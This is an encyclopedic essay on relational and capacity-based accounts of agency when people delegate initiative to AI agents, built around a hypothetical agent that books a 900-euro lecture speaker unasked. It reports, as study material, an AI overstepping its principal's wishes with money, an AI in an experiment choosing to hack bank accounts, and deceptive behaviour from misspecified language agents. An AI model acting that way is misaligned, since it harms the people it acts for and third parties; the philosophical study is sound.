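# Human–AI co-agency: relational accounts of agency when initiative is delegated to AI systems

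## What does it mean to hand initiative to an AI system?

Human–AI co-agency is action that people and AI systems produce together, with neither party's share sufficient alone. Agency, in the widest philosophical sense, is the capacity to act, or the exercise of that capacity, and philosophers dispute what more it requires. The subject belongs mainly to the philosophy of action, which studies the difference between what a person does and what merely happens to her. It became a practical subject with the arrival of AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a mail account or a payment card. The name "agent" comes from engineering, and calling a system an agent, or saying that it "chooses" or "decides" as users do every day, does not establish whether it has agency.

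Initiative is deciding that now is the time to do something, as distinct from carrying out what someone else has decided. A person hands over this part of the deciding, along with the work, when she gives an AI agent a goal for the coming year and lets it start work whenever the goal seems to require it. A word processor, by contrast, does nothing until someone types. The agent acts on behalf of this person, who is called the principal. She delegates when she gives another party the authority to act for her and keeps the power to limit or revoke it. Her goals, and the limits and powers that go with them, form the mandate. In a standing delegation, the mandate lets the delegate choose when to act, without a fresh instruction each time.

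### How much people already hand over

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, covers the coding agents that the company's own researchers use. In October, the agents finished without human help an estimated 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they assign, so the rise does not isolate a gain in ability. This matters less when the figures are used as evidence about delegation, because the agents finished nearly half of the shorter tasks without human help, whatever the mix of tasks.

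The rates also varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at watching training runs (the long computations that produce a new model) for problems, and 25 percent of the time at writing the code that serves finished models. Watching a run is closer to taking initiative, because the agent has to recognise when something has gone wrong, and nobody can tell it in advance when that will happen.

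In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI systems the regular work of their own research organisation, Epoch AI, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. The two best models averaged 65 percent. That is too low for them to be safely left alone, but people are leaving AI systems alone anyway. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analyses the use of Codex, OpenAI's tool for delegating coding and other office work. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who asked for at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold. More than a tenth of users run three or more agents at once at some point in the week, and they are unlikely to follow each one closely.

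Most of this is still work that somebody asked for. Consumer assistants go further. Proton's *What is proactive AI* (2026) defines proactive AI as AI that acts without a prompt, and gives Meta's assistant Muse as an example. Siegler (2026) notes in *Profoundly Proactive* that Muse still topped Apple's App Store six weeks after its launch, but he thinks most people have no idea what to do with such an assistant.

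### Means, occasion and end

"Leaving it to the agent" can mean that a principal lets the agent decide how to reach a goal, when to act on it, or what the goal is.

The choice of means is the easiest thing to delegate. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025; working paper, updated July 2026) uses the example of a driverless taxi. The taxi would be useless if the passenger had to specify every action on the way, so she names a destination and the vehicle decides the rest, including split-second swerves when there is no time to consult her. The paper's cinema example looks more like initiative. Someone asks an AI agent to buy a film ticket for a given evening, and the agent, without explicit prompting, checks the schedules and reviews, considers what the person tends to like, and pays. The agent chooses the film, but only after the person has decided to go to the cinema that evening.

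In another of their examples, by contrast, a household robot has to keep the food supply replenished. It must learn what the household eats, check the fridge and cupboards, notice what is missing, and order it. Nobody tells it that the milk has run out. Each order requires a new decision that it is time to buy, and the owner leaves all of those decisions to the robot. The example is close to real life. *Your AI agent will run your errands* (MK, 2026) describes an IT consultant in Bengaluru who kept throwing out groceries he had forgotten he had, and who is now building an AI agent.

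Standing delegation lets an AI agent choose both when to act and which of a very large range of actions to take. Control over timing is unremarkable by itself. A motion-sensitive light switch has it in a limited sense, as does a robot vacuum cleaner that starts up from time to time to check for dust, but the switch has only one response and the vacuum cleaner has few more. A taxi can reach its destination in many ways, but it waits for a passenger.

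Chai and Railton observe that, for now, people specify most of the goals of AI agents, and the systems are free to form sub-goals and carry out plans. In practice, people who delegate the means also delegate part of the goal, and the vaguer the instruction, the larger that part is. For example, the instruction "keep the food supply replenished" does not settle whether to include the biscuits that the owner is trying to give up. A robot that orders the biscuits, or leaves them off the list, has decided a small part of what the goal was.

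### The lecture series

Suppose the organiser of a lecture series gives an AI agent access to her email, calendar and payment card, and tells it to keep the series running for a year on 6,000 euros. (Technology experts in CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* (2026) advise people to think twice before giving an agent their payment card.) When a speaker cancels, the agent books a replacement for 900 euros in the organiser's name, on its own initiative. She finds out the next morning and objects.

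The goal was hers, at least in outline. The agent chose the means and also decided, without her, that it was time to spend 900 euros. She could object for several reasons. She might think the fee is too high, or she might have preferred an empty evening to this speaker. If she would have picked the same person at the same price and minds only that the decision was made without her, her objection is purely about initiative.

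This case raises three questions. The first is who acted. The organiser was not involved that day, but the agent could have done nothing without her card, her name and her instruction. The second is whose act it was. This is a separate question, because when a secretary books a hotel room for a manager, the secretary does the booking and the manager has the room. The third is who answers for the act, both to the replacement speaker, who expects a fee, and to the organiser, who does not want to pay one. Some philosophers fear that for certain harms nobody answers, although somebody ought to, and they call this a responsibility gap.

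### What it takes to act

Any answer to "who acted?" depends on a view of what acting is. Most philosophers start from a view that goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) and Donald Davidson (1963). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* divides this view into a standard conception and a standard theory.

According to the standard conception, agency is the ability to act intentionally, which is closely tied to acting for a reason. On this view, a reason consists of a goal and a belief about how to attain it. The organiser wants the series to run, believes that the AI agent will keep it running, and so hands over the card. Unintentional actions also count as exercises of agency when they derive from intentional ones. If you turn on the light and alert a burglar without meaning to, alerting the burglar is still something you did, because you turned on the light intentionally.

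The organiser started the AI agent on purpose, and the speaker was engaged as a result. But people usually stop describing later results as things a person did once another agent steps in. If a man lends his car to a friend who drives it to Lyon, the man has not driven it there. So whether the organiser engaged the speaker, in the way that you alerted the burglar, depends partly on whether the AI agent is an agent in the philosophers' sense or something more like the light switch.

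The standard theory adds a claim from Davidson that an event is an intentional action just in case the right mental states, such as desires, beliefs and intentions, cause it in the right way. (Anscombe instead tied intentional action to the agent's own knowledge of what she is doing.) Philosophers have been trying to specify "the right way" ever since Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight and danger of the man on his rope. The thought of loosening his grip so unnerves the climber that his grip loosens. His mental state causes exactly the movement it gave him reason to make, yet he does not let go on purpose, or even act at all.

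Most philosophers agree that agency involves initiation by the agent. Defenders of the standard theory take this to mean that the agent's own mental states cause the action, while their opponents believe agents have the power to start something without a reason or prior intention. On both views, an agent can initiate an action without taking the initiative. For example, a courier initiates every step of her walk across town, but someone else decided that the parcel should go today.

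The standard theory holds that mental states cause actions, so applying it to AI systems raises the question of whether they have any mental states. Followers of Daniel Dennett's instrumentalism see no deep obstacle, because they think it is right to ascribe beliefs and goals to a thing when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Realists require the right internal states, with the right content, and it is far from obvious that AI systems have them. Davidson himself thought that only creatures with language could have such attitudes, and so denied them to animals, but he was not considering AI systems that can write a letter to a replacement speaker.

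One way past the impasse is to define the states by what they do and leave open what they consist of. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit take this approach in *Group Agency* (2011), a book about whether organisations such as companies can be agents. On their account, a system is an agent if it has states that represent its environment, has motivational states that specify how it requires the environment to be, and can process both so that it intervenes when the two don't match. A state counts as a representation because of what typically causes it, how it combines with other states, and what behaviour it produces, so a system made of silicon can have representations just as one made of neurons can. A program that plays Go seems to qualify as an agent, since it tracks the state of the board and makes moves that tend towards victory. The lecture-series agent seems to qualify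 too, since it registers a cancellation, has the goal of keeping the series running, and acts to bring the series back in line with that goal.

Many readers will feel that this was too easy. Chai and Railton in effect reply by describing agency along seven dimensions, each a matter of degree, instead of looking for a threshold for agency. The right-hand column applies these dimensions to the organiser's agent.

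| Dimension | The capacity to… | In the lecture series |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | detect and represent the environment, one's own state and the available behaviours | The agent registers the cancellation and the ways to fill the date |
| Goal-directedness | have or acquire goals and direct resources at them | It works at keeping the series running |
| Expectation | assign expected values to the available behaviours | It ranks a replacement above an empty evening |
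| Decision-making | select and initiate behaviour by expected value or other criteria | It engages the replacement |
| Planning and self-monitoring | form and carry out sequences of actions over time | It makes 6,000 euros last a year |
| Learning | detect gaps between expectation and outcome, and revise | It would ask first next time, after the objection |
| Autonomy | exercise the other six more or less without outside control | It acts before the organiser hears of it |

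Every system then has an "agential profile" rather than a single score. A sponge larva cannot plan, but it swims towards light, avoids immediate threats and finds a place on the reef to anchor. A robot vacuum cleaner has a similarly limited profile. Chai and Railton see little reason not to call either one an agent, as long as we keep its limits in mind, because its behaviour makes sense as the pursuit of a task. A grain of sand may follow the same path as the larva in the current, but its movement does not make sense in that way.

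Others think this approach uses the wrong criteria for agency. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) reports on a May 2026 symposium of philosophers and AI researchers at which two speakers denied that current AI has any agency. Anandi Hattiangadi argued that large language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and that they reproduce patterns in linguistic data that happen to resemble the behaviour of agents. Xabier Barandiaran argued that genuine agents actively maintain themselves and that some outcomes matter to them. An organism dies if it fails to find food, whereas the AI agent loses nothing if the lecture hall stays empty. He suggested calling such systems intelligence without agency.

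Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre made a related point at the same meeting: AI agents pursue goals that others have assigned to them, whereas agency in the philosophical sense means pursuing one's own. This proves less than it seems to, because a gardener who follows a client's plan is still an agent, although she also has goals of her own and can quit. Jeff Sebo, who distinguishes minimal, intentional and rational agency, warned the symposium against holding AI to a stricter standard than people, whose aims are also shaped by biology and upbringing. Chai and Railton treat having goals set by others as a feature of current AI systems, not as part of the concept of agency.

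### Looking inside, looking between

Although these philosophers disagree, they mostly locate agency in something an entity has in itself, whether that is a set of mental states, a functional organisation or a living body with something to lose. These are individualist, or capacity-based, accounts of agency.

Autonomy fits the description less neatly than the other entries in Chai and Railton's list. The organiser could reduce her agent's autonomy by taking back the card, without changing anything inside the system. An individualist can answer that the agent still has the capacity and just can't exercise it, as a locked door does not take away anyone's ability to walk. But the ability to book a speaker in someone else's name is not much like the ability to walk, because it seems to depend on that other person.

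Relational accounts hold that agency depends on relations between entities, or consists in them. This is a stronger claim than the undisputed one that relations help to bring agents about, as when parents raise children or engineers train models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Andrea Westlund, makes a similar distinction for the neighbouring notion of autonomy, where a view is genuinely relational only if it treats relationships as part of what autonomy is, and not merely as among its causes. To find out who engaged the speaker, an individualist will examine the organiser and the AI agent separately. On a relational account, even a complete examination of each could miss the answer, which would lie in the mandate, the organiser's power to withdraw it, and what the speaker could reasonably take a message in the organiser's name to mean.

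## Does agency belong to the human–machine combination and not to its parts?

Some relational theorists would say that only the organiser and the AI agent together could engage the replacement speaker, so neither of them did it individually. On this view, called the hybrid-agency thesis, agency belongs to the human–machine combination and to none of its parts. The label comes from the philosopher Sadjad Soltanzadeh, who criticised the thesis in 2024 but also rejects individualist accounts. The theorists he criticised wrote mostly about guns, aircraft and hospital scanners, years before people could give a computer program a payment card and a goal for the year.

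### Where the relational theories start

Bruno Latour, a French sociologist of science, gave the broadest definition of an agent, as anything that makes a difference to what happens. The test is whether events would go differently without it. Driving in a nail with a hammer differs from doing it without one, so the hammer takes part in the action. A shepherd and her dog can keep sheep in a field, and barbed wire can do so more reliably, though Latour did not mean that the wire wants the sheep to stay. He thought there were many degrees between fully causing something and doing nothing, and that things can allow, encourage or block an action without determining it.

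Latour (1999), in *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, discusses the American dispute over gun control. One side holds that guns kill people, which would mean that a decent citizen can turn into a criminal by picking one up. The National Rifle Association answers that people kill people, which would make the gun a neutral tool that lets a killer do faster what he would have done anyway. Latour rejects both views because they assume that the person and the gun each have a fixed nature before they meet. In the case he thinks most common, a man who wanted only to injure someone finds, with a gun in his hand, that he wants to kill. Neither the man nor the gun had that goal before, so Latour concludes that the actor is somebody else, a "citizen-gun". He argues more generally that action is a property of associated entities. Flying, for example, belongs to an association that includes planes,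 airports, launch pads and ticket counters. He treats the network of associations as basic and holds that people and things get their roles from their place in it.

Barad (2003), a physicist and feminist philosopher, holds that relations come first and that the things related emerge from them. Barad models this view on Niels Bohr's interpretation of quantum experiments. Light that passes through two slits makes the striped pattern of a wave. If experimenters alter the apparatus so that it shows which slit the light went through, the stripes disappear. Bohr concluded that "wave" and "particle" describe light together with a particular apparatus, not light by itself, and he called that whole a phenomenon.

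Barad takes phenomena to be the basic units of reality everywhere, and replaces "interaction", which suggests two things that existed before they met, with "intra-action". On this view agency cannot be an attribute of a person or a machine, because neither exists before they intra-act. Agency is instead the ongoing rearrangement of the world. Barad denies that this is a loose analogy from physics and argues that nothing justifies confining Bohr's point to laboratories. However, the organiser existed and had opinions about speakers' fees before she installed the AI agent, so it is hard to think of her as a product of their relation.

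The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek takes the basic unit to be the relation between people and their world, which he says technology nearly always mediates. His *The Technological Mediation of Morality* (2007) uses the example of the ultrasound scans that Dutch hospitals offer in pregnancy. A foetus of eleven weeks measures about 8.5 centimetres and weighs 30 grams, but on the screen it looks as big as a newborn baby and seems to float free of its mother's body. The scan also measures the fold of the neck to estimate the risk of Down's syndrome. The parents therefore encounter the foetus both as a person and as a possible patient. They also now have a decision to make, and even declining the scan is a decision.

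Verbeek regards whatever the parents decide about the pregnancy as a joint effort of humans and technology. Without the scanner, they would have had nothing to decide or would have decided on some other basis. He calls intentionality "a hybrid affair" and places agency in the combination of person and device. But he also admits that artefacts have no consciousness, cannot do anything deliberately, and can direct people only where human intentions support them. The partnership is therefore unequal, because only the parents would have intentions on their own.

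The sociologists Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer, in *Technik und Handeln* (2002), grade agency to close the gap between classical theories of action, which allow only humans to act, and the looser way people talk about software agents and robots that work for us. Rammert's *Where the action is* (2008) sets out their three levels. At the level of causality, an entity only has to have an effect, so a cash machine and a bank clerk do the same thing when they hand over money. At the level of contingency, it can behave in more than one way and select among options. At the level of intentionality, people use words such as "believe" and "intend" to steer or interpret what it does.

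The scale applies to humans as well as machines, and humans are often low on it. Rammert says that only five percent of people's activities involve reflected intentions. The lecture-series agent reaches at least the level of contingency, since it could have booked someone else or left the evening empty.

Rammert treats the "hybrid constellation" of people, machines and programs as the unit of action. He asks who flies 200 tourists to Tenerife. The autopilot does most of the flying, the automatic landing system sometimes prevents the captain from intervening, and the airline chose the route and the departure time. Rammert concludes that the whole constellation flies the tourists, rather than the captain alone, with agency spread unevenly through it. He wrote in 2008 that in most such constellations machines follow orders in a hierarchy. He saw few examples of what he called framed interactivity,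 in which loosely connected units choose for themselves within a common frame. A standing delegation to an AI agent fits that description well, with the mandate as the frame.

### The case against capacities

Soltanzadeh treats concepts as tools and does not claim to have discovered what agency really is. He wants a concept of agency that explains how people and machines work together and can help to govern technology. He thinks capacity-based accounts are the wrong tool for this purpose, and gives three reasons.

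The capacities that supposedly define an agent may belong to the human–machine combination rather than to either part. A sailor navigating with a map and radar, for example, makes decisions that neither she nor the devices could make alone. (Whether the devices become part of her mind is a separate dispute.) In *Extended Creativity*, Gaggioli, Bartolotta and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that when people and generative AI systems solve problems together, creativity emerges from the interaction and does not reside in either one. They do not extend this claim to what they call the support mode, in which the AI system is a tool and the person keeps full control.

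An individualist can accept all of this by attributing the capacity that emerges from a pairing to the pair itself, much as List and Pettit attribute such capacities to companies. The argument therefore counts against the view that every agent is a single human being, but it is compatible with a capacity-based approach that includes some larger agents.

Working with machines can also weaken a person's capacities. People tend to trust an algorithm's output over their own senses, which psychologists call automation bias, and they lose skills they no longer practise. Soltanzadeh concludes that we should not expect a person's abilities to stay the same once she starts working with a machine. That is good advice, but it is a weak argument against the notion of a capacity, because we need that notion to say what she has lost.

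His remaining argument is stronger. An operator can stay alert and step in when a machine goes wrong, but she can also get tired, panic or lose concentration, and nobody can hire an operator who has only the useful capacities. What happens in practice may depend on capacities that no theory of agency mentions, such as the capacity to sleep. The organiser of the lecture series can judge whether a talk is worth 900 euros, but she was asleep on the night of the cancellation.

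Individualists never claimed that people use all their capacities all the time. But Soltanzadeh is right that anyone who predicts how a human–machine pairing will behave by listing the human's powers of reasoning will often be wrong. (He aims this mainly at proposals to keep machines under "meaningful human control".)

### Where does the combination end?

If we cannot work out who did what from a list of individual capacities, we might attribute agency to the human–machine combination alone. Soltanzadeh objects partly on practical grounds, because courts have to find the people who did wrong and would have nobody to hold liable if only combinations acted. That inconvenience is a serious fault to someone who judges concepts by their usefulness, but it does not show that the thesis is false. A defender could answer that the law can assign liability without first settling who acted, as it does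 when an employer has to pay for damage that an employee caused.

Soltanzadeh's other objection is harder to answer. Suppose a soldier watches a radar screen for incoming missiles. According to the hybrid-agency thesis, neither the soldier nor the radar set detects a missile, because the agency belongs to the radar–operator pair. But the pair reports to a commander, who can fire an anti-missile system, and all of them together form a unit that shoots missiles down. This unit is also a human–machine combination, so by the same reasoning the unit is the agent and its parts, including the radar–operator pair, are not. The unit belongs to an army, which may fight alongside allied forces. If the same reasoning applies at each step, only the whole alliance of states can detect a missile.

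The theorists' own examples grow in the same way. Latour's flying association includes ticket counters. Rammert's list for the Tenerife flight runs from the pilot and the jet engine to the aviation industry and its research plans. In the lecture series, the combination would soon include the organiser's bank, her email provider and the company that trained the model. It might also include the speaker who cancelled, since the cancellation created the need for a replacement.

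One way to stop the growth is to tie each combination to an outcome. The pair can then be said to detect the missile and the unit to intercept it, and both statements can be true. This keeps the smaller combinations from disappearing, but it does not determine where any of them ends, because the radar set also needs a power supply and a maintenance crew.

Barad holds that an apparatus has no inherent outer boundary. Practices set the boundary, through what Barad calls an agential cut. Latour has a more concrete version of this idea, in which the number of participants depends on whether something has gone wrong. An overhead projector in a lecture room counts as one thing, and hardly anyone notices it until it breaks down. Then repairers arrive and it becomes a lens, a bulb and other parts, each with its own job.

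This describes the lecture series rather well. While the bookings go smoothly, the organiser thinks of the whole arrangement as "an agent". On the morning she objects, she begins to distinguish the model, the instruction she wrote, the card and the spending limit she never set, because she wants to know what to change. She will then say that different parts did different things, which she cannot say under the hybrid-agency thesis.

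Latour probably would not forbid it either. He writes that the participants in an action must share responsibility for it, and that they can take provisional roles as actors. Soltanzadeh's label fits Barad better than Latour.

### Agency as impact

Soltanzadeh's own proposal is that agency requires relationships but belongs to the parts. He suggests that an agent is an entity that has an impact on the people who attribute agency, by playing some role in what they do or decide. An asteroid that hits a planet outside the Milky Way is not an agent, because it makes no difference to any human activity. An alien hermit on a remote planet is not an agent either, however intelligent it is.

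Agents can then exist at several levels at once. In the air-defence example, the radar set is an agent because it shapes what the operator notices, and the radar–operator pair is an agent because it shapes what the commander believes. The commander is an agent because he decides to fire, and the unit is an agent because shooting down missiles affects the tactics of friendly and enemy forces. An investigator can look at larger or smaller combinations, or go back to the people who designed the radar, without taking agency away from anything else.

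Agency also comes in degrees, because impact does. Soltanzadeh distinguishes six channels through which an entity can have an impact. Four belong to the situation in which people use a system: goal setting, sensation (gathering information), evaluation (working out what the information means) and action. Action in his sense requires no intention, so a missile acts when it destroys its target. The other two, design and regulation, usually happen earlier and elsewhere. Regulation includes laws and the rules that a manager or commander sets.

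The organiser of the lecture series set the goal for the year. But Soltanzadeh counts a commander's decision that a particular object should be shot down as goal setting, and by that standard the AI agent also set a goal when it decided that this particular evening should have a new speaker. That decision was the initiative the organiser had delegated. Soltanzadeh's scheme has no separate channel for initiative, but initiative draws on at least three of its channels, because the agent had to notice the cancellation, judge that it mattered and resolve to do something about it. The agent also judged that 900 euros was an acceptable share of the 6,000, and it made the booking. The organiser contributed nothing to sensation, evaluation or action that night.

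She had more influence through regulation. She capped the year's spending, and she could have added a rule requiring the agent to ask her before committing more than, say, 300 euros. The developers had influence through design, by building a product that can spend money without asking.

Soltanzadeh writes that whoever sets the goals has traditionally been ranked as having the most agency, but that AI can change this order. If a doctor just follows a diagnostic system's recommendation, on his account, the system has more agency than she does, even though she formally makes the final decision. By the same reasoning, the AI agent had more agency than the organiser in choosing this speaker. Over the whole year, the organiser may still have more, because she can rewrite or end the agent's mandate. Soltanzadeh offers no common scale for adding up the channels, so his account cannot settle who had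 more overall. But it is more useful to the organiser than attributing the choice to the human–machine combination, because it identifies places where she could have intervened.

### What individualists can answer

Individualists can reply that depending on something in order to act does not make it part of the agent. A cellist needs air to carry the sound of a concerto, but the air does not perform it, and they can say the same about Latour's ticket counters. They can even agree that the organiser and the AI agent produced the booking together, with neither contribution sufficient alone, and still deny that a third agent produced it.

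This answer looks weaker when a device changes what a person is trying to do. The parents in Verbeek's example had a decision to make because of the scan. But people have this effect on each other too. A friend who asks whether you have ever thought of moving to Lisbon may give you a new decision to make, but if you move, the friend does not become part of the agent who moves. An individualist can likewise call the scanner an unusually powerful influence and still attribute the agency to the parents.

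This objection doesn't refute agency as impact, which already allows the parts to be agents. A harder problem for the account is that a thing's agency can vary even when the thing stays the same. Soltanzadeh imagines one doctor who disregards a patient's ultrasound image and another who relies on the same image. On his account, the ultrasound equipment is an agent only for the second doctor. He accepts this, and similarly says that a technician has more agency in a company that listens to her than in one that doesn't, even if she does the same work in both.

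Someone thinking of buying the scanner, however, will want to know what to expect from it in the next clinic, and that depends largely on what the scanner can do. OpenAI's success rates for its coding agents are similarly useful because they describe what the agents can do with a given kind of work across many occasions.

Suppose the lecture-series agent's invitation had landed in the speaker's spam folder. The agent would still have noticed the cancellation, compared the candidates and made the same choice, but with far less impact. Or suppose ten other organisers install the same system and give it the same instruction. It will probably book speakers overnight for some of them too. We can record each booking's impact separately, but to explain why the bookings are so alike we have to mention what the system is able and disposed to do.

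Soltanzadeh accepts that capacities matter. He points out that a vacuum cleaner cannot recommend chess moves, so it can never have that kind of impact. But he argues that agency consists in the impact, not in the capacity behind it. The two sides now agree about most of the facts and disagree about which of them to call agency.

The choice of what to call an agent looks more important in the case of dice. If someone rolls a die to decide which of two jobs to take, the die has a decisive impact, and Soltanzadeh accepts that a die used this way is an agent. By his measure, the die would have more agency in that decision than a careful adviser whom the person ignored. But we already knew that the outcome depended on the die. Calling it an agent adds nothing to that and doesn't help us predict the next throw. By contrast, when we call a Go program an agent, we can expect it to answer a new threat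 with a new move.

Rammert, although he is a relational theorist, largely agrees. He thinks the concept of agency adds no insight into hammers or record players, which can be described well enough in mechanical terms. It becomes useful when a system can behave flexibly, search for information and change its course. He means to grade only performance, without asking what kind of thing is performing, but a system can perform these actions only if it has the capacity to, so his grading depends on capacities too. A theory of delegated initiative needs his distinction between such systems and simpler devices, because someone can roll a die to choose between two speakers, but the die can't respond if one of them cancels.

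Soltanzadeh concedes that capacity-based accounts suit human rights better than his own does. He cites the philosopher James Griffin, who argues that every human being, whether slave or feudal lord, has a capacity for agency, and that human rights exist to protect it. Impact would be a poor foundation for such rights, because people often need them most when they have the least impact. For example, a prisoner whose letters nobody opens has very little effect on anyone's decisions but deserves as much protection as anyone else.

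The concession also matters for delegation. If the organiser falls ill and the AI agent runs the lecture series alone for six months, she will have less impact on each booking and the agent will have more, but her claim to be consulted about what it does in her name will be as strong as before.

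## Is agency a status that people confer on one another and on machines?

Some sociologists and anthropologists think that agency depends on recognition, just as a claim to be consulted counts only among people who recognise it. On their view, someone is an agent because others treat her as one, and in particular because they hold her to account for what she does. Being a referee is similar. Someone is the referee because the players and the league accept her decisions, so you couldn't identify her by measuring how fast everyone on the pitch can run.

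*Follow the Norm* (2026), a paper about the rationales that language models produce, takes its definition of accountability from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. An actor is accountable when it has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can question it and pass judgment, as a minister does before parliament. Accountability in this sense requires at least two parties, so if agency requires accountability, nobody can have agency alone.

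The idea has origins outside AI. *A Social Status Conception of Agency* (2000), a Georgetown University dissertation, argues that agency is a socially conferred status, rejecting the usual accounts of it as free will or authentic choice. It concludes that oppression damages agency itself, as well as hurting people who already have it.

### Thirty years of definitions

Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, apply the idea to AI research, asking what researchers since the mid-1990s have meant by "agency". They searched Google Scholar for phrases such as "language agent", read the most cited results for their definitions, and traced citations back to the works each definition came from and forward to those that took it up. From these they picked a small number that they considered exemplary. This close reading can show what kinds of definition influential researchers used,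 but not how common each kind was.

They then marked the definitions against a grid adapted from the linguistic anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman, who describe agency in terms of flexibility and accountability. For the 1990s, Timaite and Castelle compare six definitions:

| Element | What it involves | Definitions that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Flexibility: control | determining whether a piece of behaviour occurs | 6 of 6 |
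| Flexibility: composition | designing one's behaviour to accomplish something | 6 of 6 |
| Flexibility: anticipation | foreseeing how others will react | 1 of 6 |
| Accountability: evaluation | receiving praise or blame, and giving reasons on demand | 0 of 6 |
| Accountability: entitlement | having a right to do something and to give reasons for it | 0 of 6 |
| Accountability: obligation | having a duty to do something and to give reasons for it | 1 of 6 |

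Cristiano Castelfranchi, who worked on systems in which many programs interact, is the exception, and the only entry in two of the table's rows. He thought autonomy was a social notion, and that an agent might owe another agent a favour in return for help. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook is more typical. It defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, so a thermostat counts as an agent.

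Timaite and Castelle find the same habit in recent work on language models. Alan Chan and colleagues wrote in 2023 about the harms of systems with "increasing agency", and an OpenAI white paper from that year used the word "agenticness" for a property that could make systems more helpful. Timaite and Castelle say it is nonsensical to claim that agency is increasing.

### More agency, or more of something else?

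In support, they cite the linguistic anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote in 2001 that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured". She wanted researchers to study how particular societies, at particular times, decide who counts as an agent. English speakers can leave this vague, but grammar sometimes makes it easy to observe. In Samoan, for example, a speaker can mark the boy who threw a rock differently from the boy who fell, which gives an anthropologist a clue about whom the speaker regards as the agent.

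If agency depends on the observer, two people can disagree about whether a chatbot is an agent even when neither has overlooked any of its properties. In 2024, Fabian Anicker and Florian Golo Flaßhoff ran an experiment with ChatGPT and then surveyed the participants. According to Timaite and Castelle, some participants regarded the chatbot as an agent and others did not. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbots' apologies, found a similar split over whether chatbots are responsible for what they do. The most common answer, at 39 percent, was that chatbots are only code and cannot act on their own, while 31 percent pointed to the developers and users behind them.

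Disagreement about whether something is an agent doesn't by itself show that agency depends on the observer, just as past disagreement about whether whales were fish didn't show that being a fish does. Anicker, Flaßhoff and Frank Marcinkowski have a better reason for turning to the observer, which is that this gives sociologists something to investigate. They propose studying when people start treating AI systems as agents instead of asking what agency really is. Anicker has since begun a project, described in DIID's *Large Language Models as communicative actors*, to test whether a language model affects people's attitudes and intentions differently when they attribute agency to it, a question the experiments could answer without settling what agency is.

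On this view, agency can still increase. Timaite and Castelle think that people are ascribing agency to AI systems more often as language models spread. People also ascribe it by degrees. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) cites earlier research in which people credited AI systems with a moderate capacity to plan and act, but little capacity to feel. If agency is whatever others ascribe, and they ascribe more of it to more systems, then agency is increasing, and Timaite and Castelle can deny only that the increase takes place inside the model.

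The models themselves, or at least the products built on them, have also changed. OpenAI's coding agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks between March and October 2026. Researchers can report this change, and grade systems by who sets the goal and who chooses the means, without using the word "agency". Anyone who accepts Ahearn's advice can replace "increasing agency" with "doing longer tasks with less instruction" without weakening a warning about the harm such systems might do. So Timaite and Castelle may be right about the word, but the researchers they criticise would lose little by giving it up.

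### Who gets the blame?

Timaite and Castelle care about the word "agency" mainly for political reasons. They draw on the sociologist Monica Casper, who argued in a 1994 article on what makes a fetus an agent that attributing agency to things other than people is a political act, which can draw attention away from human power and accountability. She was criticizing the kind of theory that Latour made famous.

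Weber and Suchman (2016), in *Human–machine autonomies*, have a similar worry about weapons that select and fire at targets without human deliberation. Humanitarian law permits killing in war only where someone can tell combatants from non-combatants, and it requires that humans answer for the killing. Weber and Suchman therefore treat a weapon's autonomy as a product of what people say and do with machines, not as something intrinsic to the weapon. On this approach, an inquiry into a weapon that "chose" the wrong target would still have to examine the people who built it, bought it and described it as autonomous.

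Timaite and Castelle extend the worry to commercial AI. A company that has persuaded the public that its product is an agent can blame the product when something goes wrong. They particularly fear that legal personhood for AI systems would allow "agency washing", in which a corporation escapes liability for what its product did.

Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, tested whether describing an AI as an agent changes how people assign responsibility. They gave 122 students a story about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose advice on treating a cold put several people in hospital and killed one. One version made Dr. A.I. the grammatical agent, describing how it tried to give good advice and made an error. The other described it as a tool that a company had created. The students rated everyone's responsibility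 on a scale from 1 to 100.

In a regression that controlled for the students' experience with AI, those who read the agent version held the company less responsible, as Timaite and Castelle would expect. But the company's average rating was slightly higher in the agent version (72) than in the tool version (69). Petersen and Almor put little weight on the averages because so many ratings bunched at 50 and 100. The effect on the company was also stronger among students with more experience of AI, whom Petersen and Almor had expected to be harder to sway. If calling the product an agent protected the company, it did so only slightly, since with either wording the company got a much higher rating than Dr. A.I., which averaged about 50.

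A system's actions seem to matter more than what people call it. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told participants about an AI system that hacked bank accounts to make money. When the user ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the system's at 47. When the user asked only for money and the system chose to hack, the user's blame fell to 50 and the system's rose to 74. When a further experiment included the developer, participants judged the developer a major cause of the harm, which lowered the causal ratings of the user but not those of the AI system.

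AI researchers can also call a system an agent and still blame its makers. Timaite and Castelle discuss an early paper on "language agents" by Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2021), which traces deceptive behaviour to designers who specified the wrong thing. Timaite and Castelle grant that this keeps humans accountable, but object that it leaves the word "agent" with hardly any meaning. They may be right, but this complaint is different from the political one.

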